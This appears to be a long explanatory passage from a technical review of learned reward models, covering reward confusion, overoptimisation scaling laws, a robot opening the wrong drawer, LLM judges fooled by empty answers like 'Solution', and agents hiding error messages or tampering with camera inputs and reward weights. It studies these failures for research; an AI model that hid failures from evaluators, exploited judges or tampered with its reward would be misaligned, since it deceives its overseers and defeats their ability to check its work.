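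Missing inputs can be as harmful as unnecessary ones. In a version of Feeding where the learned reward worked well, hiding the food from the reward network cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. When trained on the hand-written reward, an agent that also could not see the food succeeded 99.0% of the time. An agent could therefore learn the task without seeing the food, as long as the reward depended on the food.

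Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. When a simulated judge got just under 3% of comparisons wrong, the agents did much worse, even though the network's test accuracy stayed high. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse agents than networks with 98.5%, so choosing the most accurate network would not have produced the best agent.

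The researchers selected tasks where this failure occurs, so the results do not show how common it is. On another task, making a simulated animal run fast, the learned reward was roughly right once the network had 7,140 comparisons. That reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. The networks also never received comparisons of the trained agent's behaviour, which would have included the spinning arm.

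*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion. A later section covers a separate problem, in which a policy learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

### What a network keeps from its pretraining

When the training data are consistent with several rewards and the network starts from a pretrained model, the pretraining partly determines which reward it learns. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten leading reward models for chatbots. Developers made each one by taking either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma and training it further on comparisons.

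The researchers had each reward model score possible one-word answers to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models based on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The difference was medium-sized by the usual standard (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

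Different training data cannot explain all of this. One developer trained reward models from the Gemma and Llama base models on the same comparisons, and the highest-scoring answers were still variations of "Love" for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama. Even before preference training, Llama gives higher probability to the achievement words as an answer, and Gemma to the relationship words.

To see whether more data would remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma models with identical settings on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The gap shrank as the data grew, but mostly closing it took about 100,000 comparisons. In a run with 77,000, the gap stopped narrowing after the first third of training. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000. Another team's models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, but that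 team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

Identical comparisons produced different rewards, which is important even though neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake and one-word answers are very different from real conversations. The robot judges *RoboReward*, *Large Reward Models* and *Robometer* all start from Qwen3-VL, so they may share leanings that none of their developers chose. However, Christian and colleagues tested only language models, and a video judge could inherit something quite different, such as an idea of what a finished task usually looks like. Pretraining is also much of why such judges can score new tasks, so developers cannot simply do without it.

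### Judges who cannot see everything

The comparisons can mislead if judges see only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume a judge who considers what could have happened given the visible evidence, and rates the behaviour by its average return over those possibilities. Standard training treats this rating as if the judge had seen everything, so the agent learns to maximise the return the judge believes it earned.

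In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try installing CUDA, a software package that needs them. The second installation works half the time. The judge sees only a log of messages, and the agent can run the second installation with error messages hidden. The true return is 11 if both installations succeed, −4 if the second fails visibly, −5 if it fails and the agent hides the error, and 1 if the agent stops after the drivers.

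A hidden failure and an early stop produce the same log. If the judge assigns them equal probability, the log's expected value is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Try to install CUDA and show errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try to install CUDA and hide errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

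Training selects the policy that hides errors, even though the judge knows that errors can be hidden and suspects it half the time. With these numbers, training would select the open policy only if the judge were more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors in this way deceptive inflation, which means that the judge overestimates the agent's policy more than the truly best policy, and that the agent's policy has a higher apparent return. The definition does not require the agent to intend to deceive.

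The other failure, overjustification, occurs when an agent gives up true return to keep a judge from underestimating it. In a second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can try to add NumPy, a Python library, which again works half the time. By default, a successful installation produces no message. The true return is 6 for a quiet success, 5 for a success with a long log that the user does not want to read, 0 for a failure and 1 for not trying. The quiet installation has the highest average true return, 3, compared with 2.5 for the one with the long log.

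Suppose a sceptical judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success. The silent log is then worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so the quiet policy appears to earn 0.75 and the long-log policy 2.5. The agent learns to write long logs. If the judge instead puts the chance at 90%, the silent log is worth 5.5. The agent can produce that log every time by installing nothing, so it learns to do that, which is deceptive inflation again. Making the judge more suspicious therefore does not always solve the problem.

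Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training selects a policy that is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. They assume that the same events always produce the same evidence. The proof rests on a simple identity:

apparent return − true return = overestimation − underestimation

Switching from the policy with the highest true return to the one with the highest apparent return raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

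If developers knew exactly what judges see and believe, they could account for it in training. In tests with simulated judges, doing so produced the best policy in three of four cases where the standard method had failed, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. It failed in the fourth case, the CUDA example, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. The judge's choices therefore determine only an average of the two rewards. A reward with an enormous bonus for succeeding in hiding mode, and a matching penalty for succeeding openly, would fit every comparison. Unlike potential shaping, this kind of ambiguity can change which policy is best.

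These environments have only a handful of states, so they show how the failures arise but not how often they occur. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead evaluators who had a partial view or too little time.

Judges of the campfire agent would have the same difficulty if they saw only its camera view. When the agent turns away from a dying fire, trusting judges may assume the fire is still burning. The network will then learn to reward turning away. Giving the network a microphone or a longer window would not correct this, because the network would use the extra information to predict the judges' mistaken ratings.

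### Too few examples of what the agent will do

Even with perfect judges and no misleading cues, a network may have seen too little of the behaviour that the agent eventually adopts. Lukas Fluri (2025), in a summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, sets out when a low training error rules out a bad policy. The measure of how bad a policy is is called regret:

regret = (best return − policy's return) / (best return − worst return)

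Regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. If the best return is 10, the worst is −10 and the agent gets 5, its regret is 0.25. All three returns use the intended reward.

The policy determines which inputs a frozen network receives, so those inputs may differ from the network's training data. Fluri and colleagues call low training error combined with high regret an error-regret mismatch.

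They do find a guarantee. If the training data include every action in every state, then a sufficiently low average error ensures that the best policy under the network has low regret under the intended reward. The required error depends on the rarest combination of state and action. As a share of the reward's range, it is at most:

share of the data that shows the rarest combination × acceptable regret / √2

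Suppose the rarest combination makes up one millionth of the data and designers accept a regret of 0.1. The average error must then be below 0.00000007 of the reward's range, which no real network is likely to reach. A tighter analysis would not raise this limit much, because Fluri and colleagues prove that the true limit is at most √2 times higher.

The requirement is so strict because an average error can be small despite a large error on a rare event. If ten of a million training examples show a burning forest, and a network is wrong only about those ten, but by the full range of the reward, its average error is 0.00001 of that range. It would look nearly perfect in any test on similar data. But if the network gives the burning forest the highest score, the agent will learn to start forest fires, and they will become common.

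Designers might instead decide in advance that an average error of 1% is good enough. Then any bad policy whose behaviour makes up less than 1% of the data could be the one the network scores highest. If there are at least 100 bad policies with no behaviour in common, no dataset can rule them all out, because their behaviours can't each make up more than 1% of the data. Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in countless styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these will be very rare in the training data.

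Chatbot developers usually penalise a policy for moving too far from the model it started as. Fluri and colleagues prove that this penalty does not restore the guarantee if the starting model gives bad answers a sufficiently low probability. Developers often use the starting model to generate the answers for training the reward network, so answers that the model almost never gives rarely appear in the training data.

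All of these are worst-case results, in which a dataset counts as unsafe if even one conceivable network fits it and leads to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that network. A real network's errors are not random, and it may well generalise correctly from burning trees to a burning forest. Fluri accepts that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

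The experiments by Tien and colleagues are stronger evidence of a practical problem, because their networks came from ordinary training and were not constructed to fail. In two of the three tasks, the agents trained with these networks were almost useless. The experiments show that accuracy on recordings from one source is poor evidence about an agent that goes on to behave differently. They do not show that a nearly perfect network would fail in the same way, because the networks' accuracy of 93% to 98% is far from what the theorem requires.

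## What happens when an agent optimises a fixed reward network?

Training an agent against a frozen reward network is a search for behaviour that the network scores highly. Behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the network is wrong about it. The training algorithm receives only the score, so it strengthens both kinds. A rare mistake, like the high score for a burning forest in the previous section, can therefore determine most of what the agent does.

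Suppose the campfire network scores 999 out of every 1,000 clips correctly but gives the remaining one, a sunset, the highest score. A program draws clips at random and keeps the one with the highest score. It keeps a sunset about 1% of the time if it draws 10 clips, 10% if it draws 100, and 99% if it draws 5,000. The network's accuracy stays at 99.9%, so the increase comes entirely from drawing more clips.

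Reinforcement learning searches differently, by making high-scoring behaviour more likely on the next attempt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how high scores usually go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy into regions that the training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

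### How much more common does each behaviour become?

Developers often limit the search by charging the agent for moving away from its starting policy. The agent then maximises:

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's attempts. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The number β sets the price of change, so a small β allows strong optimisation. The policy with the best trade-off has an exact form, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state as a theorem:

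new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide the results by their sum so they add up to 1. The formula follows because, at the optimum, reward − β log(new/old) must be the same for every possible attempt. If it were higher for one attempt than for another, shifting some probability to the first would improve the total.

Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first it succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and fails in some other way in 69%. The reward network scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, and β is 0.5.

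| Outcome | Old probability | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The network ranks success above opening the wrong drawer, yet both become much more common. The robot opens the wrong drawer more often because doing so scores far higher than the failures that make up most of its starting behaviour.

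With a lower β, the order of the top two scores starts to affect the results. The next table shows the results with the original scores and with the scores for success and the wrong drawer swapped.

| β | Success | Wrong drawer | Success (swapped) | Wrong drawer (swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 31% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 33% | 42% | 57% |
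| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

Stronger optimisation eventually eliminates the wrong-drawer outcome with the original scores, but with the swapped scores, success more than doubles and then collapses. In either case, developers who looked only at the first two or three rows would see the robot improving. Real networks also give different scores to attempts with the same outcome, so the result of very strong optimisation depends on which outcome the highest-scoring attempts have.

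### New agents trained on old rewards

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports one of the earliest tests of a frozen reward network. The researchers first trained agents and reward networks together, collecting comparisons of new clips throughout. They then froze the reward network from the most successful run in each of nine games and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

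The new agent, trained with a finished network, did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with a changing one, even though a finished network should give a better training signal. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the predicted reward rising dramatically while the game score plummeted.

When an agent found a loophole during joint training, clips of it exploiting the loophole soon reached the annotator, whose answers taught the network to give that behaviour a lower reward. The predicted reward still sometimes rose during this training while the score dropped, but only temporarily. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback.

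*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) called this problem a relearning failure and looked for its causes. One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. A simulated judge compared clips of a first agent while it learned, and the reward network was trained on those comparisons. The researchers then froze the network and trained new agents on it. They varied the first agent's practice from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. When the first agent practised more, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

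McKinney and colleagues think the clips explain this. After long practice, the agent ran well in nearly all of them, so the network learned little about how every new agent stumbles at first. Christiano and colleagues had the opposite problem in Pong, where the comparisons covered only beginner agents' play and left out skilled play.

In a second test, false rewards came from a lack of comparisons. Agents in a small grid world earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first agent rarely left that room, so few comparisons covered the outer one, and the network gave some squares there very high scores by accident. Some new agents did better than the first, but almost as many ended with a return near zero. Averaging five networks, a method covered in a later section, prevented these failures.

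These were simple tasks, and longer practice did not clearly make relearning worse in the grid worlds. Still, both projects found that a reward network can help produce an excellent agent and yet be a bad reward once it is frozen, because the agent's success also depended on the corrections along the way.

### When a rising score means falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the intended reward changes as optimisation continues. This would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. The model labelled 100,000 comparisons between replies to written prompts. The researchers used these comparisons to train and test smaller reward networks with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, then optimised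 a language model against each small network and tracked the gold reward.

They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the reward network picks the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain R in gold reward follows these formulas:

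best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the β in the previous formula. In both cases the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls. Overoptimisation is training past that peak. Raheja and Pochhi give a quadratic formula for reinforcement learning that differs from the one Gao and colleagues fitted.

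Suppose, as an invented example, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, and falls back to zero at d = 5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gain peaks at about 1,400 replies and returns to zero at about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore stays close to the starting policy. Reinforcement learning can move much further away, and its gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

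The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right for very small d, where it gives an infinite slope.

Random errors alone would not produce a peak. Suppose each score is the gold reward plus noise, both follow a bell curve, and the gold reward has four times the variance of the noise. On average, 80% of any gain in the score is then a gain in gold reward, so the expected gold reward keeps rising with the score. For the gold reward to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned from ordinary replies that longer is better. Past some length, extra words stop helping, but the score keeps rising. They attribute most of the β term to errors of this kind.

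Larger reward networks had a smaller β, so their gold reward took longer to fall. More comparisons also helped, although networks trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

Two results are more surprising. A policy with 6 billion weights reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though one might expect a stronger model to find the network's errors sooner. Adding a KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, as ending training early would have, but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. The first result is based on only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the second may depend heavily on the training settings.

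The study leaves out some sources of error. The gold model had no human weaknesses, such as favouring answers that are confidently wrong. It also had the same architecture as the networks that learned from it, so their scores may have matched its scores more closely than they would match a person's. The policies were too weak to manipulate the reward network deliberately, and the researchers caution that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

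Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which adjust a language model using the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward, the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how large the KL divergence budget should be for a given number of comparisons.

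### The wrong drawer

All these studies detected the fault from a fall in the intended reward. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) tested Robometer and RoboReward, the two robot reward models described in the section on training. They, however, found a case where success kept rising while the robot also learned to do the wrong thing.

In the main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. Robometer receives eight camera frames, spread evenly over the attempt, and the instruction "open the middle drawer". It returns the probability of success at the last frame, which is the only reward for the attempt.

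The starting policy had learned by imitating demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts, with the reward network frozen. Luo and colleagues then tested the policies on 512 fixed starting conditions and classified every attempt using the simulator's internal state, which the reward networks never receive.

The control was the same policy trained in the same way on a true reward, which measured how far the middle drawer was open at the end as a share of the required 54 mm. Policies trained in simulation also ran on a real robot arm, without further training, for 120 trials per reward. The last row of the table gives results for a repair described below.

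| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True reward | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Repaired Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on either judge raised both success and wrong-object failures, while training on the true reward raised success and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the extra failures. Chance is not a plausible explanation. Across eight runs with each reward, Robometer and the true reward differed by 8.3 percentage points (p = 0.0002). On the real robot, all three policies trained on Robometer also opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on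 the true reward.

Robometer's developers recommend a different set-up, in which the robot is also rewarded for progress and an attempt ends once the probability of success exceeds 0.6. With this set-up, wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points. In a separate set of attempts, the 0.6 threshold accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second starting policy and compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. The robot mostly learned to open a drawer, though often the wrong one. Among 2,560 pairs of attempts, only 45 changed from success to a wrong-object failure, while 189 changed from another kind of failure to a wrong-object failure and 302 from another kind of failure to success.

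### Why the usual checks passed

Developers commonly check that a reward network separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But of the 424 failures, 352 were other failures, in which the robot usually achieved little. Robometer separated these from successes easily, with an AUROC of 0.914. Between successes and the 72 wrong-object failures, it was 0.539. The overall figure is the weighted average:

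(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

A judge that could barely distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one looked good because most failures were easy to recognise. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot behaviour, argues more generally that accuracy tests overstate a judge's value for training because they use attempts from policies that have not been optimised against it.

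Further tests showed that Robometer responded to the words "open" and "drawer" but hardly to which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", the average score for successful drawer attempts fell from 0.68 to 0.01. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one.

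The reweighting formula explains why rising success was misleading. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored far above average, so both became more common. Only comparison with the true reward showed that success should have risen further, and developers who use a learned reward normally don't have a true reward.

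### Predicting the fault before training

If optimisation is weak, the formula reduces to the rule that an outcome becomes more common when its average score is higher than the average for the attempts it can replace. Developers can apply this rule before training by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes, scoring every attempt and comparing the averages. This took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

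In the drawer task, any attempt could have ended with the wrong drawer open instead, so the relevant average covers all attempts. The choice of average matters in a second task, where the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. For this task, the rule compares the score for stacking the decoy with the score for stacking the target.

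Robometer generally gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. When that cube was a decoy of almost the same red as the target, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase decoy stacks in this arrangement and target stacks if the cubes swapped places. They predicted no increase in decoy stacks in a third arrangement, where the decoy was sometimes blue.

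| Arrangement | Prediction | Decoy stacks before | Decoy stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the favoured position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in the favoured position | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Near-red or blue decoy in the favoured position | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on the true reward eliminated the decoy stacks, so the task was learnable. With the same frozen network, whether the agent learned the task or its opposite depended on the positions of two cubes. Robometer would have seemed safe to use if it had been tested only in the second arrangement.

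The rule gave the right answer in all nine studies to which Luo and colleagues applied it, including two that they examined only after training. Its numerical predictions are rougher. When they reweighted the starting attempts to match the rise in Robometer's score, the formula predicted that wrong-object failures on the drawer task would rise by 7.2 points, but they rose by 10.2. The formula accounts only for changes in how common existing behaviours are, whereas training also creates new ones.

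The formula should work best when the policy can only choose among fixed options. To test this, the researchers froze the movement policy and trained a selector to choose one of 24 noise patterns, from which the policy generates its movements. Across 26 settings, the predicted changes in wrong-object failures closely followed the measured ones (rank correlation 0.89). In two drawer runs, optimisation was strong enough to reach the state in the bottom row of the swapped example. Out of 64 attempts, successes fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

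The check can warn developers only about wrong outcomes that someone has already thought of and labelled. It also needs examples from the starting policy, so if the robot never touches the upper drawer at first, the developers have nothing to score.

### Putting the other objects back

Wrong-object failures grew from the first checkpoint onwards, so training more gently would not fix the reward. Luo and colleagues instead removed the evidence that produced the false score. After each attempt, they restored the simulator to each of the eight frames, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the images again and gave them to the same Robometer network. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed.

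On the drawer task, this lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Policies trained on the repaired reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward. Decoy stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%.

Re-rendering the images without moving anything did not help, so the improvement came from putting the objects back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, made things worse. Training with it reduced successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had involved nudging another drawer.

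The repair requires no labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore every object's position. Developers who know those positions can often write a true reward, as Luo and colleagues did for both tasks, so the repair is most useful when they have no rule for success. It cannot clean up camera images from a robot that is learning in the real world, which has no simulator state to restore. The real-robot results come from policies that had finished training in simulation.

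It also corrects only one kind of error. If the robot made the middle drawer look open without opening it, the re-rendered images would look just as convincing. The experiments cover only two tasks, so they do not show how many other tasks have a wrong object that the robot is likely to choose.

### Judges that reward empty answers

The judges in these robot experiments score images. For language tasks, developers increasingly use generative reward models, like the one in DeepSeek-V4. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that such judges extend reinforcement learning to creative writing and other tasks that have no exact answer, although their scores only approximate the intended reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues add that the policy inherits the judge's blind spots, because it learns from one model's approximation of human values.

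A policy can learn to fool a judge even when the judge is given the correct answer, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and had to decide whether the response was correct. One training run collapsed when the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

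The reweighting formula alone does not predict such a complete collapse. A correct answer also earns the full reward, and when the policy can answer the question, that answer starts out far more likely than an empty opening phrase. The collapse probably happens because one phrase fits every question, so each update makes the same few words more likely, whereas correct answers differ from question to question.

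Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten empty responses, including a blank space, a full stop and a colon. The table shows how often each judge accepted them. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | Agreement with people |
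|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| The same, trained on 160,000 judgements | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with 20,000 empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

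The larger Qwen model agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. As with the drawers, the standard test contained too few of the inputs that mattered. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current judges.

Larger judges were not consistently better at resisting empty responses. Among seven Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion weights had the best combination of accuracy and resistance, and the two largest were worse. The smallest accepted the fewest empty responses, but its judgments barely matched people's.

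Letting the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was also unreliable. This lowered the largest Qwen model's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge compared only the response and the reference answer, worked much better in mathematics. On one set of school problems, the largest model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning problems, where the judge often needs the question to understand the answer.

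Retraining was the most effective defence. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to an existing set of 160,000 judgements. A judge trained on the combined data rejected nearly all ten empty responses, even though none of them appeared in the added data. But most of the improvement over the untrained 7-billion-parameter model came from the original 160,000 judgements (see table).

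These tests used a fixed list of inputs, but a policy in training would keep trying new ones. A search for phrases similar to those on the list soon found more, including "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted as the answer to 16.1% of the school mathematics problems.

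## Can the agent raise its reward by changing what the network sees?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was learning to grasp objects from people's comparisons of video clips of its behavior. The robot placed its hand between the object and the camera, and the evaluators mistook this for a grasp. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

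The failures in the previous section occurred because the networks gave the wrong scores for what the observations showed. With the robot hand, as with the picture of a fire in the first section, the observations themselves were misleading, so even flawless training labels would not have helped. An agent that can change what the network sees can therefore raise its reward without finding any error in the network's weights.

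### Misleading views, altered inputs and altered rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of tampering. Input tampering changes how task-relevant facts appear in the reward function's input in ways the designers didn't intend, for example by taping a picture to the camera lens. Turning the agent's head also changes the camera image, but designers expect that. Reward-function tampering changes the rule that turns inputs into reward, such as by overwriting its code or corrupting the feedback that trains it. Neither term covers a reward function that gives a high score to the wrong situation without being tampered with.

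The campfire agent could run into all three problems. If it looks at a sunset, the camera records the scene correctly but the network scores it wrongly. If it hangs a picture of a fire in front of the lens, it tampers with the input. If it changes the bias in the network's last layer from −2.5 to 100, it tampers with the reward function, and every window scores at least 100. An agent with access to the file could change the weights even if the network is frozen, because freezing only stops the training procedure from changing them.

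The robot hand is a borderline case. The robot did not touch the camera, and every grasp requires it to move its hand close to the object, but the image of a hand over the object had stopped being good evidence of a grasp. Nothing suggests that the robot planned this, since training reinforces any behavior that scores well, including one that first creates an illusion by accident. Planning would make the problem worse, because an agent with a good model of the world could work out tricks in advance instead of finding only those it happened to try.

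Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's current view of that area. On one square, the agent can tape a picture of a diamond to its lens, where it stays as the agent moves. The policy that earns the most reward is to cover the whole view with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area. For reward-function tampering, they point to a bug in some versions of *Super Mario*, where a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to set its own score.

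### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideally intelligent agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. Their agent has prior beliefs about which environment it is in and a utility function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible history. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected future utility. No computer could run this agent, because it considers every computable environment that fits its history. The idealisation is useful because any failure must come from what the agent maximises rather than from a lack of intelligence.

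The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors:

o_t = d(e_t)

Here e_t is what the environment sends, o_t is what the agent receives, and d is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first, d passes everything through unchanged.

Ring and Orseau first consider an agent whose reward is part of its observation, so it can use the box to set that reward to 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. The agent expects an average reward of more than P if it uses the box and less than Pr̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't, where the second bound assumes full reward if the box isn't real. It therefore uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at lower values of P. If r̄ is 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 71%.

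An agent with a reward network is closer to the second case, the goal-seeking agent, whose utility depends only on the sequence of observations. It gets utility once, when the observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose a convincing fake takes three steps and the real task takes eight. The fake is worth at least P × 2⁻³ and the real task 2⁻⁸, so the agent chooses the fake once P exceeds 2⁻⁵, or about 3%. The utility function doesn't favor the real task, because both routes end with observations that satisfy the same formula.

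How much an agent uses the box depends on its utility function. An agent that gets utility for predicting its next observation also uses the box, to make its observations predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge does not use it constantly, because the agent learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

These results are informal arguments, not full proofs. They describe what the objective favours once an agent has explored enough to know its options, including the box. An ordinary agent that never comes near a picture of a fire may never learn that such pictures give reward.

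### A picture of a fire, with prices

In the first section's toy example, an agent that spent five of its 20 steps fetching wood and the rest by a real fire earned a total reward of 11.5. With a picture and a recording that produce the same features as the fire, the agent needs no wood, so it earns 1.2 at every step, for a total of 24.

But the picture gives no heat. With the flame and crackle features at 0.9 and 0.7, the reward is 1.5 times the health reading. If the cold lowers health to 0.5, the picture gives a reward of 0.75 per step, or 15 in total, which is still more than the real fire gives. The real fire gives more only if health falls below about 0.38. A sensor that is hard to fool can therefore make honest behaviour the better option even if the other sensors are easy to fool, but only if it has enough weight in the reward and the agent can't tamper with it.

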